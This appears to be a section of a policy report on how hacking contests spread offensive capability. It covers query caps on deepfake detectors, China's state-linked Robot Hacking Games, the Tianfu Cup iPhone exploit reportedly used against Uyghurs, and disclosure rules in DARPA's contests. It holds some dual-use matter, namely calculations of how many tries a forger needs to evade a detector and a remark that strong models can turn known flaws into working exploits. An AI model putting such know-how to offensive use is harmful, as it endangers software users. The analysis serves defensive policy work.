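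One proposed remedy is tiered access. A few trusted organizations would share the strongest detectors. Nonprofit hubs would vet journalists and fact-checkers, give them weaker detectors, cap their queries and monitor for misuse. If an item could do serious harm, the hub would send it to a stronger detector. The proposal is the informed judgment of ten experts from media, technology and human rights, gathered in three workshops, and nobody has tested it.

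Capping queries to a detector works only if the detector is good. Leibowicz and colleagues calculate that a forger needs 1,000 variations on average to get past a detector that is 99.9% accurate. If the variations are independent, a cap of 100 queries leaves the forger about a 10% chance. But the winner of the 2022 DeepFake Game Competition missed 22% of fakes, so a forger would need only four or five tries on average, and the same cap would hardly matter.

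Tiered access to detectors would mainly stop people who copy methods from others, the attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. It would not stop an intelligence service, which could steal a journalist's password, as Leibowicz and colleagues concede. It could also leave newsrooms in poorer countries with no detector at all. And if the experts share their best detectors with too few people, fewer researchers will work on improving them.

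### People trained by contests

*Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa, 2024) describes China's system of capture-the-flag contests as the most comprehensive in the world and tracks 54 that recur every year. Government bodies sponsor many of them. The first Robot Hacking Game had the stated aim of finding and training talent, and a university in the army branch responsible for hacking oversaw the Qiangwang Cup, a contest for college students.

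There is little evidence that contest training led directly to attacks. The clearest lead is a 2024 WIRED article about Dakota Cary's research, which examined whether students in one state-sponsored contest had attacked a real target. The Atlantic Council's *Dakota Cary's research in WIRED on Chinese hacking competitions* (2024) reports only that they may have.

It is also hard to know what entrants would have done without the contests. Most already had some hacking skill, so a contest probably helps governments find people to hire more than it teaches new skills. In the United States, some finalists took their skills into defense. Cybersecurity Dive, for example, describes Trail of Bits' work with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. The same experience would also help someone who wanted to attack those devices.

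### China's Robot Hacking Games

The best-documented thing to spread from any of these contests is the idea of machines competing at hacking. Cary traces China's Robot Hacking Games, in which automated systems find, exploit and repair flaws, to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, which Chinese officials had followed since its announcement in 2014. Xu Guibao, a government researcher who helped write China's AI plans, called Mayhem's brief lead over some human teams the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity". In 2017, he urged China to speed up its work on "offensive and defensive robots".

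The first Robot Hacking Game, held in Wuhan later that year, imitated DARPA's final, including the colored lights on the server racks. Twenty-two teams entered, three of them from abroad. The National University of Defense Technology, a military academy, won, beating a Cyber Grand Challenge finalist among others. Officials from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, helped supervise the contest. Military bodies began to run such contests in 2019. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, tried to acquire technology from the Cyber Grand Challenge winners, according to a 2017 CyberScoop report that Cary cites.

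China would probably still have pursued the technology without DARPA's contest. AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go and the WannaCry malware outbreak also shaped Xu's thinking, and President Xi had made cyber power a national goal in 2014. DARPA supplied a public demonstration and a ready-made format. China then held at least seven contests in that format by 2021, while DARPA never held a second and split the research into separate programs. If China gained on the United States, this difference in follow-up probably mattered more than anything DARPA published.

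It is unclear whether the games produced usable weapons. Cary found in 2021 that nobody had yet built a complete system, though some components were advancing. Outsiders know little about the games, and the army presumably controls what becomes public, as Schneier notes in *AIs as Computer Hackers*.

One connection between the games and real attacks is Integrity Technology Group, which by Cary's account hosted all the games and owns the format. The US sanctioned the company in January 2025. The Record's *US sanctions prominent Chinese cyber company for role in Flax Typhoon attacks* reports the Treasury's allegation that the company supplied infrastructure to state-backed hackers in 2022 and 2023. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of using the issue to smear the country, according to ABC News' *Beijing-based cyber group protests US sanctions for its alleged role in hacks*. The allegation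 concerns infrastructure, and nobody has publicly linked a tool from the games to those attacks.

### The Tianfu Cup

In one case, attackers appear to have used a contest entry. Until 2017, Chinese hackers won many of the prizes at Pwn2Own, an international contest whose organizers tell the affected companies about each flaw so they can fix it before the details are public. That year the head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, argued that researchers and their discoveries should stay in China. The Conversation's *A Chinese hacking competition may have given Beijing new ways to spy* reports that China then barred its citizens from contests abroad and set up its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, in 2018.

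The first top prize, $200,000, went to Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360 for an attack that took control of the newest iPhones. Google later found hacked websites attacking iPhones, and reports identified the targets as Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Apple confirmed that the attacks lasted about two months. According to Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021), they began just after Zhao's win and continued until Apple's fix, and the US government also connected them to the contest.

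Zhao denied any involvement and suggested that the attackers had probably started after the patch came out, but Threatpost notes that Google and Apple both documented use before then. Another possibility is that the attackers found the flaw themselves, and Google's researchers said that an unnamed attacker had also discovered it. The timing makes independent discovery less likely but doesn't rule it out.

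The attackers might have obtained the exploit without a contest, since a government can also buy exploits from its own security industry. But under Pwn2Own's rules, Apple would have heard about the flaw at once and could have started fixing it. The contest created the danger by attracting a working attack on a phone in everyday use and leaving that attack for weeks in a country whose government wanted it.

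### Rules that limit the spread

The rules of the American contests kept them from producing such an attack. Systems in the Cyber Grand Challenge needed working exploits, but only for software that ran nowhere else. AIxCC used real software but required only a crash, so entrants had no reason to write the code that turns a crash into a break-in.

The crash rule protects less than it did in 2025. The *ExploitGym* tests showed that a strong model can now turn many known flaws into working attacks. Someone with such a model and a released flaw-finder can find flaws and build attacks from them, at least against software without the standard protections.

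Delaying a release can help if defenders use the time. DARPA held back the data but released the systems immediately, which kept specific flaws secret but did not limit the general ability to find them. The systems' dependence on the contest's cloud then caused an unplanned delay. From August 2025 until OSS-CRS appeared in March 2026, outsiders had trouble running most of the systems, while the finalists used them to find 83 flaws. A planned head start, like the one Anthropic gave its partners in Project Glasswing, could also have included the maintainers.

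Patches spread so slowly in Lohn and Jackson's data that details published 30 days after a fix would reach attackers while many users were still exposed.

Telling the vendor first does little to disrupt a contest, because the organizers can still award the prize and show the attack on stage. It also works for contests where nobody expects real flaws, as it did for the 27 found in AIxCC. But it depends on organizers who want the flaw fixed. DARPA could bind its finalists by withholding prize money, but nobody has similar leverage over a government that runs its own contest and wants to keep the winning entry.
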